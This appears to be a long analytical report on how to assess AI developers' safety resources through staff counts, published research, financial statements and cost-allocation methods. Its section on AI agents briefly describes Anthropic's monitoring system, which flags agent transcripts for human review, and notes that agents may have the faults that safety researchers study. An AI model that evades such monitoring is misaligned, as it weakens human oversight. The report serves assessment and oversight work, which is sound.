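| Anthropic | No number | Teams for alignment, interpretability, red teaming, safeguards "and more" |
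| Google DeepMind | No number | No answer to this question |
| Meta | No number | Names of its safety and security teams |
| Z.ai | "10+" | One centre for immediate product safety |

The other four companies in the index, SpaceXAI (listed as xAI), Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not return the survey. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Even the one number is hard to compare over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Much of the post-training team's work, such as teaching models to follow instructions, was probably dual-purpose at best. The 2026 answer of "10+" covers only the Safety Center, so the apparent fall may reflect a narrower definition. It also has no upper limit.

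OpenAI's subteam lists in the two surveys are identical except that the 2026 list adds Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI could have doubled or halved its safety staff between the surveys without changing anything else on the list.

Zvi cites a September headcount of about 5,300 for Anthropic. The 60 to 140 safety FTEs in the invented example would be 1.1% to 2.6% of that headcount, but there is no public figure for the actual number. Safety staff as a share of research and engineering staff would be more informative than as a share of all employees, because hiring salespeople lowers the share of all employees without taking anyone away from safety.

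Counts by outsiders don't fill the gap. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates staff across the whole field, but one reader objected that it includes Google DeepMind and leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It also lists the reader's own research centre as having 25 full-time-equivalent staff, although perhaps only a quarter of them work on the governance of transformative AI.

### When a safety team closes or merges

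OpenAI's answer to the 2026 survey, which named Johannes Heidecke as one of two leaders of the company's technical safety research, was out of date within weeks. Stan (2026) reported on 11 July, in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described his replacement as an executive in charge of both.

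In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described this as part of a restructuring. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

What people work on now matters more to an assessor than whether their team still exists. Suppose a developer closes a team of 30 full-time safety staff. Afterwards, 20 continue the same work under new managers, 6 split their time equally between safety and products, and 4 leave the company. The team's headcount falls from 30 to zero, but the developer has lost only 7 full-time equivalents of safety work. The headcount would also fall to zero if all 30 moved to product work, but the loss would then be 30 full-time equivalents.

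OpenAI closed its mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved all seven members to other teams, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. That work is different from technical safety research, so it would probably be wrong to count the closure as a loss of seven safety researchers.

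Merging safety and research teams may help safety researchers find problems earlier and give them more influence over the fixes, because they work alongside the people training the model. But they may also report to a manager who is responsible for releasing the model on time. A merger also makes safety staff harder to count, because a team list no longer separates them from everyone else. A developer should therefore start recording staff time by project before merging its teams, or nobody will be able to compare safety staffing before and after.

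### What the count leaves out

A large team of junior testers may find every serious fault in a model and still be unable to delay its release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. An assessor should record who can delay a release, who can overrule them, and whether anyone has used either power. A breakdown of safety staff by seniority also helps, because a developer could replace ten experienced researchers with ten graduates and report the same headcount.

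An assessor who looks only at the total will also miss turnover. A developer with 100 safety staff at the start and end of a year may have kept all of them, or lost 40 and hired 40 others who need months to learn its systems. The OECD notes that users of research statistics often ask how many people join and leave, and a safety report should include both numbers.

Contractors should be counted, but separately from employees. The OECD recommends this for outside workers who contribute to an organisation's own research. If contractors were left out, a developer that replaced 20 employed red-teamers with 20 contractors would seem to have cut its testing. Staff at an independent organisation that evaluates the model are different, because they do their own research and their employer may already count them.

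Researchers also need enough compute, and members of OpenAI's former Superalignment team complained that they struggled to get it. Anthropic's compute per safety researcher can be estimated only roughly. If safety research used just under 4% of the company's estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents, it had about 47,000. That would be about 235 per researcher if Anthropic had 200 safety researchers, or 94 if it had 500. The calculation combines figures from different dates, and a few large experiments could use most of the chips, which an average wouldn't show. Still, it illustrates why a larger safety staff may be able to do less if its compute doesn't also grow.

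### When AI agents do much of the research

AI agents make these staff figures harder to interpret. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the measurement on internal records such as Slack messages, and found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

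Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at once that month, but it would be a mistake to count them as staff, because an hour of an agent's time clearly isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. Running around the clock, the agents would work about 5 million hours a week, as many as 126,000 people on 40-hour weeks. Yet Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Research speed also depends on compute and on waiting for experiments to finish, so the agents may have contributed more labour than the speed-up suggests.

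A better conversion starts from the work done. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) defines a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

If a safety researcher spends 20 hours on tasks that would have taken 60 hours without AI, the factor is 3, and the agents have saved 40 hours, or one person's working week. But someone has to guess how long the tasks would have taken. People also give agents work they would never have bothered to do themselves, so the hours saved may be worth less than they seem. In this analysis, the time with AI includes only ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Time spent checking an agent's work without typing may therefore be missing, which would make the factor too high.

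The conversion can also change the balance between safety and other research. Suppose a developer has 10 safety researchers and 90 capability researchers. If agents double the safety researchers' output and triple the capability researchers' output, the developer has the equivalent of 20 safety researchers and 270 capability researchers. Safety's share of the staff is still 10%, but its share of the effective labour has fallen to 6.9%. That share could rise instead if agents turn out to be especially good at safety experiments.

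The number of people overseeing agents can also stay small while the number of agents grows. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach people. If each case took four hours (an invented figure), five full-time staff could review them all. A headcount wouldn't show whether those five people supervised 3,000 agents or 30,000.

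An assessor should count people separately from AI agents. The agents' work already appears in the compute figures, so adding it to the FTEs would count it twice. A developer that cuts its safety staff because agents now do the work may be right that its research hasn't suffered, but it should show that the research has continued and that enough people remain to check it. Human checking matters especially in safety research because the agents may have the faults that the researchers are looking for.

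### Published research as a substitute

Since developers don't disclose their safety staff, one possible substitute is the share of their published research that is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated this share from 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. It used Gemini-Flash-3, an AI model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a separate trend over time for each company.

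Safety's share of Anthropic's published research fell, a trend the author called "very robust", while OpenAI's share rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023. The data don't fully support this conclusion because, as the author acknowledges, the share of safety research inside Anthropic may not have changed. The teams behind products such as Claude Code may just have started publishing more.

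Anthropic also publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which the study missed. Suppose 7 of the 10 posts on a company's main blog are about safety in one year, and 12 of 30 are two years later. The blog's safety share falls from 70% to 40%. If the company also published 15 safety posts on another site in the later year, its overall share that year would be 27 out of 45, or 60%.

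The author's main caveat is that the study counts every publication as the same amount of work, although a blog post on a company's front page is quite different from a paper in DeepMind's index. OpenAI also seems to set a higher standard for its posts than Anthropic does. The author suggests using preprints, which would make the companies easier to compare. Weighting each paper by its number of authors would bring the measure a little closer to staff time.

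Neither change would correct for secrecy. Developers don't publish most of their research on making frontier models more capable, but they have less reason to hide safety work, so safety's share of their publications may be far higher than its share of their research. DeepMind's figure is also biased in the other direction, because the company publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini models. A fall in safety's share of publications is a good reason to ask a developer about its staffing, but an assessor shouldn't use it to estimate how many people work on safety.

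## Reading the financial statements

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish financial statements. These cover the whole company, and an outside auditor examines the annual statements but normally not the half-year or quarterly ones. They help an assessor because a developer can't change its total costs by relabelling a project. But they group costs by their role in the business, such as serving customers or developing products, and safety work falls into several of these categories.

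### Where safety spending falls

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs, grouped into a few broad lines. The table shows Anthropic's costs for the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.29 billion. The last column is an inference from what each line covers.

| Line | What it covers | Amount | Safety spending likely to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | Running Claude for paying customers | $2.38 billion | Filters and monitors on those customers' traffic |
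| Research and development (R&D) | Training, research and internal use of Claude | About $9.7 billion | Safety research, tests before release, monitoring of internal agents |
| Sales and marketing | Fees to partners, marketing and probably free use of Claude | $3.2 billion | Filters on free users' traffic |
| Everything else | Management, legal work and other overheads | About $1.7 billion | Policy staff, some security |

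The cost of revenue comes from Tom's Hardware, and the sales and marketing figure from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The R&D total is derived from OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, which calculates that Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue) would be about 55.5% if half of R&D counted as cost of revenue. The actual margin was 85%, so half of R&D is roughly 30% of revenue, or $4.9 billion. "Everything else" is total costs of $16.98 billion (revenue plus the $693 million operating loss) minus the other three lines.

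The cost of a single safety measure can appear in more than one line of the income statement. When researchers develop a filter for weapons requests, their pay and the cost of their experiments count as R&D, while the cost of the chips that later run the filter on paying customers' traffic counts as cost of revenue.

The division between R&D and cost of revenue is partly a convention. OnlyCFO points out that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from model versions released in the previous six months. To keep that revenue, Anthropic has to keep developing and testing new models, so safety tests before a release are much like a regular cost of selling Claude, even though they count as R&D.

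Some costs of safety never appear as expenses. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The accounts include what it paid for security, but not the sales it may lose because the model comes out later.

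Enforcing rules on customers can also reduce revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Blocking them all at once would have cost far more than most safety programmes, but not all of that would be a cost of safety. OnlyCFO thinks most of this use came from companies copying Claude's abilities into their own models, which Anthropic has commercial reasons to stop.

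### Why the rules require no safety line

US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense, but not what the research was for. Two other sets of rules require more detail.

Segment reporting rules generally require a company to report an operating segment separately if it accounts for at least 10% of revenue, profit or loss, or assets. An operating segment is a part of the business that can earn revenue and incur costs, and whose results are regularly reviewed by the chief executive or whoever else allocates resources. A safety team sells nothing, so it will almost never qualify. A developer that runs all its products from one pool of chips may have only one segment, in which case segment reporting adds little to the main income statement.

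For financial years starting in 2024 or later, companies must also disclose significant expenses within each segment if the executive regularly receives those figures and they count towards the segment's profit. For example, if Anthropic's chief executive received a monthly figure for safety costs, and it was significant, the company might have to publish it. But the rule depends on what the company reports internally, so a developer that never adds up its safety costs would have no safety figure to disclose.

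The newer expense-breakdown rule applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, so Anthropic's first annual breakdown should cover 2027. In a note to the accounts, companies will have to divide each main cost line into categories such as employee pay, depreciation and purchases of inventory. This will show how much of R&D spending goes to staff, which is one of the largest gaps in the current figures. But the categories don't separate spending by purpose, so pay for a researcher who studies deception and for one who speeds up training will be in the same total. Rented computing may end up in a remainder that the company only has to describe in words.

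Neither rule stops a developer from publishing a safety total voluntarily. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported in September that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not include one. The public version released in October probably doesn't either, because journalists would almost certainly have reported such a figure, and it appears in neither Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the company's costs nor The Indian Express' account of its safety incidents.

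### An estimate of Anthropic's safety compute

An assessor can still make a rough estimate by combining the accounts with Anthropic's statement that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives compute and infrastructure costs of $8.945 billion for the half-year. These costs cover more than chips, as Daily Sabah lists fees to cloud providers, data centres, equipment leases and energy.

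Tom's Hardware subtracts the cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost, $640 million. The remainder is a minimum for training, research and internal use:

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

Applying the 6% to this gives the estimate for safety:

6% × $5.93 billion = about $356 million

That is 2.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year. Anthropic has not published the $356 million figure, and each step in the estimate rests on an assumption that could be wrong.

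| Assumption | What could be wrong with it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The July week was typical of January to June | The week may have included extra testing, or less than usual | Too high or too low |
| An hour of chip time costs the same for safety as for other research | Safety teams may use older chips, or expensive short-term ones | Too high or too low |
| Free access cost $640 million | This is the maximum | Too low, by up to $38 million |
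| All internal use of Claude is research | Lawyers and accountants may use it too | Too high |
| Anthropic's definition of safety covers everything relevant | It leaves out some dual-purpose work | Too low as a broad measure |
| All safety compute is research compute | Filters and monitors run on customers' traffic | Too low |
| Compute is the only cost | Staff, outside testers and grants also cost money | Too low |

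The first assumption affects the calculation most. Each percentage point in the weekly share adds about $59 million, so a typical share of 4% would give $237 million and 8% would give $474 million. Filters probably matter less; each 1% of the cost of revenue spent on them would add $24 million.

Staff pay could add a lot. OnlyCFO puts Anthropic's stock-based pay, the shares employees receive as part of their compensation, at $2.2 billion for the half-year. Dividing this by the 5,300 employees it had in September gives about $415,000 each for six months. The true average was probably higher, because Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that headcount grew by about 170% in a year, so Anthropic had fewer employees in the first half. At $415,000 each, stock awards would add $83 million for 200 safety researchers or $208 million for 500, before salaries. (Both staff numbers are invented.)

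The omissions all lower the estimate, so Anthropic's total spending on safety was probably above $356 million. That figure is not a guaranteed minimum, though, because the share could have been well below 6% earlier in the year.

The July week falls in the third quarter, for which Sacra's *Anthropic* gives compute and infrastructure costs of $9.86 billion. If research again took 66% of the total, the same method puts safety spending at $391 million for those three months, more than for the whole of the previous half-year. But Anthropic attributed much of the fall in its margin that quarter to $5 billion of costlier short-term compute. If that compute cost 50% more per hour than compute under long contracts (an invented premium), the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion under those contracts. Estimated safety spending can therefore rise partly because prices rose, which is one reason to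 compare quarters by chip time instead.

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic's donation programme cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of the company's operating expenses. This figure is unrelated to the 6% safety share of research compute, though the two could easily be confused. Sacra describes about $2 billion of the third-quarter charges as donation matching and excludes it from adjusted profit as a non-cash cost. Some of the money may eventually reach charities that work on AI safety, but it doesn't give Anthropic's own researchers more compute or staff.

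### Why capital is not a safety budget

The income statement covers what a company used during a period, while the balance sheet lists what it owns and owes on a particular date. At the end of September 2026 Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that the company earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of the year. That is nearly three times the estimated cost of its safety compute over the same months.

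If Anthropic spends a low share of its resources on safety, a shortage of cash is therefore a poor explanation. Shortages of chips and researchers are more plausible. But the cash is not evidence of safety spending, because Anthropic can use it for anything.

Two of Anthropic's funding announcements also list safety among the uses of investors' money without giving an amount for each use. When the company raised $13 billion in September 2025, it said the money would help meet demand from businesses, deepen its safety research and support international expansion, according to Banker's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025). The announcement of its $65 billion round in May 2026 listed safety, including interpretability, alongside compute, products and partnerships, according to Askayo.

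Dividing the $13 billion into equal thirds would be a mistake. Each third would be $4.3 billion, or about a third of everything Anthropic spent on operations in 2025. Since money is fungible, a company could also keep such a promise by spending the new money on safety work it had already planned. Zvi notes that Anthropic still held most of the money it had ever raised at the end of June, so a large part of the capital was still unspent.

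Purchase commitments are promises to pay for future computing capacity, and they become expenses only as the capacity becomes available. By the November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this was due within 12 months of the end of September and about $447.5 billion before 2031. Anthropic can leave some of these deals only if the supplier seriously breaches them. Besides the Google contract, they include one with Amazon for at least $110 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

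Once Anthropic has to pay for a chip whether or not it uses it, giving the chip to the safety team adds almost nothing to total costs. If the chip was serving customers, its cost moves from cost of revenue to R&D, which makes the gross margin look better. The real cost is the revenue the chip would have earned. An assessor can't tell from total costs or the operating loss whether Anthropic has moved chips towards safety or away from it.

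The contracts could also change the mix of safety resources if business went badly. The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company has plenty of cash to cover a shortfall for a while, but in a long one it could cut hiring and grants much more easily than compute. Safety researchers might then have more chips than they could use, and safety resources would look excellent if measured only by compute, even though the team was shrinking.

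### What other companies' accounts show

Alphabet and SpaceX report their AI work differently because they organise their businesses differently. Alphabet gives separate results for three segments, Google Services, Google Cloud and a collection of smaller ventures called Other Bets, but not for DeepMind. It splits the cost of its AI research between these segments and "Alphabet-level activities", a total that also includes other costs, so an assessor can't calculate DeepMind's research spending, let alone what it spends on safety.

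SpaceX reports an R&D figure for its AI segment, but that figure combines the lab's spending with X's. SpaceX's contract to rent chips to Anthropic could make the segment even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If SpaceX records that rent in the AI segment, the segment's revenue will rise sharply even if the lab spends no more on research or safety.

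OpenAI had not filed a public prospectus by the time Anthropic did, but its audited results for 2025 reached the press. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft. Those payments don't show what OpenAI used the chips for, because it would pay Microsoft the same for an hour of chip time whether it was testing a model for deception or writing advertising copy.

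Epoch AI compared spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic by dividing it into compute for R&D, other compute, staff and everything else. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports from before the prospectus and couldn't separate staff from other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
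|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

The prospectus has since provided reported figures to replace the estimates in the Anthropic column. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in total, fairly close to the $7.33 billion that Anthropic reported for 2025. But total operating expenses were $12.65 billion, so compute made up 58% of spending, not the estimated 70%. A legal settlement of $1.5 billion may explain about half of the gap in total expenses. Epoch AI also worked from a projected loss that excluded depreciation. It had called its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative", and the gap shows why filed totals, when they exist, are a better basis for a safety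 estimate than leaked ones.

The two Chinese companies' spending gives a rough idea of how much the $356 million leaves out. For every dollar of R&D compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39 cents. If Anthropic's safety work had the same mix, staff would add $120 million to $140 million, for a total of about $480 million to $500 million. The ratios are too high for this purpose because they include employees outside research. But American safety researchers are expensive and much of their work needs little compute, so Anthropic's safety staff could easily cost more than this estimate.

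## Dividing costs that safety and products share

Estimates of safety spending are less certain when a single expense serves several purposes. Suppose a developer has a cluster of chips, with dedicated staff, for testing and monitoring models. Safety researchers use it to study whether models deceive people, and product teams use it to check each new model before release. The assessor has to decide how much of the cluster's cost counts as safety spending.

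Accountants call a cost that serves two or more uses a joint cost. Biddle and Steinberg, in a chapter of Young's *Cost Allocation* (1985), reserve the term for the cost of making products that come out of the same process, such as the beef and hide of a steer. They call the cost of a shared service, such as a company's computers, a common cost. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and "joint cost" covers both here.

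Dividing shared costs is a problem even when every project is clearly either safety or product work, so it is separate from the problem of classifying dual-purpose work. Ordinary companies face it routinely. Biddle and Steinberg cite a 1981 survey of 123 large firms, more than 80% of which divided the costs of head-office management and service departments among their divisions.

### Five ways to divide one bill

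Suppose a cluster for safety research alone would cost 40 a year and one for product testing alone would cost 60, but a shared cluster would cost 70. Sharing saves 30 a year because product teams need most of the chips only shortly before a release, and safety researchers can use them the rest of the time.

Direct tracing counts only the costs that the developer's records tie to a single use. If the records contain just one bill of 70 for the cluster, none of it counts as safety spending. This method is the easiest to check, but it treats safety's use of the cluster as free.

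Incremental cost is the cost that would disappear if one use stopped and the other went on. Without safety research the developer would pay 60 instead of 70, so safety's incremental cost is 10. Without product testing it would pay 40, so the incremental cost of product testing is 30. Together these make up only 40 of the 70, because the developer would have to stop both uses to save the other 30.

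Stand-alone cost is what each use would cost by itself, which is 40 for safety and 60 for product testing. The two add up to 100, which is 30 more than the developer pays.

The assessor can instead divide the 70 in proportion to the stand-alone costs:

safety's part = 70 × 40 / (40 + 60) = 28

Biddle and Steinberg describe a version of this method that the accounting researcher Moriarity proposed in 1975. Moriarity thought of it as dividing the savings. Safety accounts for 40% of the stand-alone costs, so it receives 40% of the 30 saved, or 12. Its cost falls from 40 to 28.

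The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is each use's average added cost over all the orders in which the uses could arrive. If safety arrives first, the developer has to build a cluster for 40. If safety arrives second, it adds only 10 to the 60 that product testing already costs. For two uses the formula is the one that Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, applies to investment projects:

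safety's part = ½ × C(safety) + ½ × [C(both) − C(product)]

Here C is the cost of a cluster for the uses in brackets. Safety's share is therefore ½ × 40 + ½ × (70 − 60) = 25, and product testing's share is 45. With two uses, the Shapley value for each is always halfway between its incremental and stand-alone costs. *Industrial Symbiotic Relations as Cooperative Games* (2018) derives the same result for two firms that share operating costs.

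To see how much the choice matters, suppose the developer has a research budget of 1,000, which includes the cluster, and another 50 of safety costs that its records trace directly.

| Method | Cluster cost for safety | Cluster cost for product testing | Safety share of the research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tracing only | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Incremental cost | 10 | 30 | 6% |
| Shapley value | 25 | 45 | 7.5% |
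| In proportion to stand-alone cost | 28 | 42 | 7.8% |
| Stand-alone cost | 40 | 60 | 9% |

The safety share ranges from 6% to 9% across the methods other than direct tracing, which leaves out the cluster. A developer could therefore raise its reported share by half just by switching methods.

The 70 appears on a bill, but the 40 and the 60 are estimates for clusters that nobody has built, and the developer has an interest in both estimates. If it claimed that a safety cluster would cost 50 instead of 40, the Shapley value would rise from 25 to 30 and the proportional figure from 28 to about 32. Incremental cost would stay at 10, but the developer could raise it to 20 by claiming that product testing alone would cost only 50. An assessor should ask how the developer arrived at these estimates, and perhaps compare them with a cloud provider's price for a cluster of the same size.

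### Following a measured driver

Activity-based costing relies less on hypothetical clusters. The developer breaks a shared cost into activities and charges each user according to a driver, a measured quantity that is supposed to reflect what causes the cost. Chip-hours are an obvious driver for a cluster, since the developer probably logs them already.

Suppose the developer finds that the 70 consists of 30 for chips, 10 for staff who work only on safety tests and 30 for staff who work only on product tests. Direct tracing can now assign the 10 to safety, so the safety share rises from 5% to 6% just because the records have improved. Only the 30 for chips still needs a cost driver, because the developer would need all the chips for either use alone.

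The next table compares three cost drivers. The safety team runs many small experiments, while the product teams run a few very large jobs, mostly at the busiest time of the year.

| Driver | Safety's part of the driver | Safety cost if the driver divides only the chips | Safety cost if the driver divides the whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use at the busiest time | 10% | 3 + 10 = 13 | 7 |
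| Chip-hours | 30% | 9 + 10 = 19 | 21 |
| Number of jobs | 80% | 24 + 10 = 34 | 56 |

If the developer uses a driver to divide only the cost of the chips, safety's share of the research budget is 6.3%, 6.9% or 8.4%, depending on the driver. If it applies one driver to the whole bill without breaking it down, the share ranges from 5.7% to 10.6%. The highest figure is unreasonable, because the developer would be charging safety 56 for something safety could have bought alone for 40.

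Each cost driver suits a different kind of cost. Electricity use roughly follows chip-hours. If the developer sized the cluster for the rush before a release, peak use explains the cost of the chips better than chip-hours do. The number of jobs is a poor driver for chips because a two-minute experiment counts as much as a two-week one, but it might suit a help desk that spends about the same time on every job.

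The driver can also change how people work. If the developer divides the cost by number of jobs, a safety team can raise its apparent cost by splitting one experiment into ten. If teams pay from their own budgets, they have a reason to lower that cost instead and may run fewer experiments.

Measuring safety's use of the chips precisely doesn't show how much the developer would save without it. Safety uses 30% of the chip-hours, but if it stopped, the developer would still pay 30 for the chips. Activity-based costing works best where the cost rises and falls with the driver. For equipment that a company must buy whole, it is another rule for dividing a joint cost. Lemaire's *An Application of Game Theory*, on dividing an insurance company's operating costs among its lines of business, finds that most of the methods accountants use fail some natural requirements.

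### Thomas's objection

The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas argued in 1969 and 1974 that nobody can show that any one division of a joint cost is correct. As Callen explains the argument, such divisions are arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that no fact about the outside world could confirm or refute them. Thomas was mainly concerned with depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years a company uses it. When several assets earn revenue together, no particular part of it comes from any one asset, so in his view every way of dividing the revenue is equally justifiable.

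Callen illustrates the difficulty with project A, which costs $1,000 by itself, and project B, which costs $500. A company that undertakes both pays $1,484. B adds $484 to the total if A comes first, and A adds $984 if B comes first. The company can undertake both at the same time, so neither order is more correct than the other.

The objection applies to some of the cluster's figures more than others. Incremental and stand-alone costs are predictions of what the developer would pay in other circumstances, so they can be wrong. An assessor could in principle test the claim that product testing alone would cost 60 by stopping the safety research and checking the next bill. The Shapley value and the proportional figure are ways of dividing a bill rather than predictions. The developer pays 70 whichever is used, so no experiment could show that safety's share is 25 rather than 28.

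Thomas accepted that an arbitrary allocation may be unsuitable for general purposes but highly useful for a specific one. He also used the idea of a "range of ambiguity", which is how far the amount charged to one recipient can vary with the choice of method. For safety's use of the cluster, the range across the four methods that count the cluster is 10 to 40. Publishing that range gives readers a result that Thomas's argument doesn't undermine.

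*Matching and incorrigibility*, by Grinyer and Kouhy, still describes arbitrary cost allocation as a long-standing, unresolved problem, and suggests changing accounting practice gradually instead of abandoning it.

### The reply from cost-sharing theory

Economists who study cost sharing mostly reply that a division can be judged as fair or unfair even if no division is the correct one. Young suggests judging a principle of fairness by whether people with different interests would voluntarily agree to it. In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (1982), Young, Okada and Hashimoto had earlier used commonsense principles of this kind to compare methods of dividing the costs of water projects.

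One widely accepted principle is that no use should subsidise another. Faulhaber defined cross-subsidy rigorously in a 1975 article on public enterprises, and regulators still rely on the definition. *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, from the Australian competition regulator (ACCC), describes two tests that follow from it. A service is a source of subsidy if it pays more than its stand-alone cost, and it receives a subsidy if it pays less than its incremental cost.

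The division passes both tests if safety is charged between 10 and 40 of the 70. Below 10, product testing would be charged for costs that only safety causes, and above 40, safety would be charged for product testing. In an ordinary company each department wants a low charge, but a developer that wants to appear committed to safety may prefer to charge safety as much as possible, so the upper limit matters more to an assessor.

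People used this reasoning long before economists formalised it. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US public agency, had to divide the cost of its dams among navigation, flood control and power. In the data that Young reproduces, a system for navigation alone would have cost $163.5 million, while adding navigation to a system that already served flood control and power cost $45.2 million. The TVA said it had divided the costs by judgement and not by any one formula. Ransmeier studied the agency in 1942 and found that it had used a formula and then rounded the results. A developer that says it divided its costs by judgement may have a formula too, so an assessor should ask for it.

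The tests allow a wide range of divisions, and they become harder to apply with more than two uses. Faulhaber (2005) complains in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* that people have often misunderstood and misapplied them. With three uses, the assessor has to check each pair as well as each use alone, and sometimes no division passes. In an example from Young, each use alone costs 6, any two together cost 7, and all three cost 11. To pass, each pair must pay at most 7. The three pairs together can then pay at most 21, which counts each use twice, so the three uses can pay at most 10.5 in total, less than the 11 they have to cover.

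The Shapley value offers a more definite answer. As Young explains, Shapley proved in 1953 that it is the only method that meets all of these conditions:

- The parts add up to the total cost.
- Two uses that affect costs in the same way pay the same.
- A use that never adds any cost pays nothing.
- If the company divides each category of cost separately and adds up the results, each use pays the same as when the company divides the total at once.

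In practice, the last condition prevents a developer from choosing whichever presentation of its costs gives the better figure. The proportional method allows that choice. Dividing the cluster's 70 in proportion to stand-alone cost gives safety 28, but dividing the chips and the staff separately by the same method gives it 25, which is half of the 30 for chips plus all 10 for its own staff. The Shapley value is 25 in both cases.

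Callen uses a similar set of conditions to answer Thomas. Only one method satisfies them, so choosing it is no longer arbitrary if accountants accept the conditions. He concedes that without a uniquely justifiable method, Thomas is probably right.

This reply holds only if one accepts the conditions, which are judgements about fairness. The result also depends on what the assessor counts as one use. Suppose the developer lists product testing as two uses, one for a chatbot and one for a coding agent, each with half of the product-testing staff. If each use alone would still need all the chips, the Shapley value divides the cost of the chips equally among three uses instead of two. Safety's share of that cost falls from 15 to 10, and its total falls from 25 to 20, even though the cluster is unchanged.

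With three or more uses, the Shapley value can also fail the cross-subsidy tests. Young raises the TVA's total cost to $515 million to represent an overrun. Under the Shapley value, navigation and power then pay $380.1 million between them, more than the $378.8 million that a system for just those two would have cost.

Cost-sharing theory gives good reasons to reject some divisions and prefer others, though it doesn't show that Thomas was wrong about truth. Perhaps the most useful reply comes from Biddle and Steinberg, who argue that even if no one method suits every decision, the choice of method for a particular decision need not be arbitrary. Managers can use different allocations for different decisions.

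### Matching the method to the question

Jamison, writing about regulated utilities, similarly argues that no single measure of cost gives regulators all the information they need. An assessor of safety resources has to answer at least three questions that need different measures.

Incremental cost measures what the developer would save by cutting safety. In the example, it would save 50 in direct costs, assuming it could end all of them, and 10 from the cluster, for a total of 60, or 6% of its research budget. The 10 is entirely staff costs, so the developer would save it only when those people left or moved to other paid work. The figure also leaves out the value of the chip-hours that cutting safety research would free, which may be far more than 10 when chips are scarce.

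Stand-alone cost is the right measure of the cost of replacing the safety work. A regulator might need it to decide whether an independent laboratory could take over the research, or a board might need it before closing the product that pays for most of the cluster. Here it is 50 + 40 = 90, or 9% of the research budget, provided the direct costs would be the same elsewhere. A developer can honestly publish 90 as a replacement cost but shouldn't call it spending, because if the product teams counted the cluster in the same way, the company would report 30 more than it spent.

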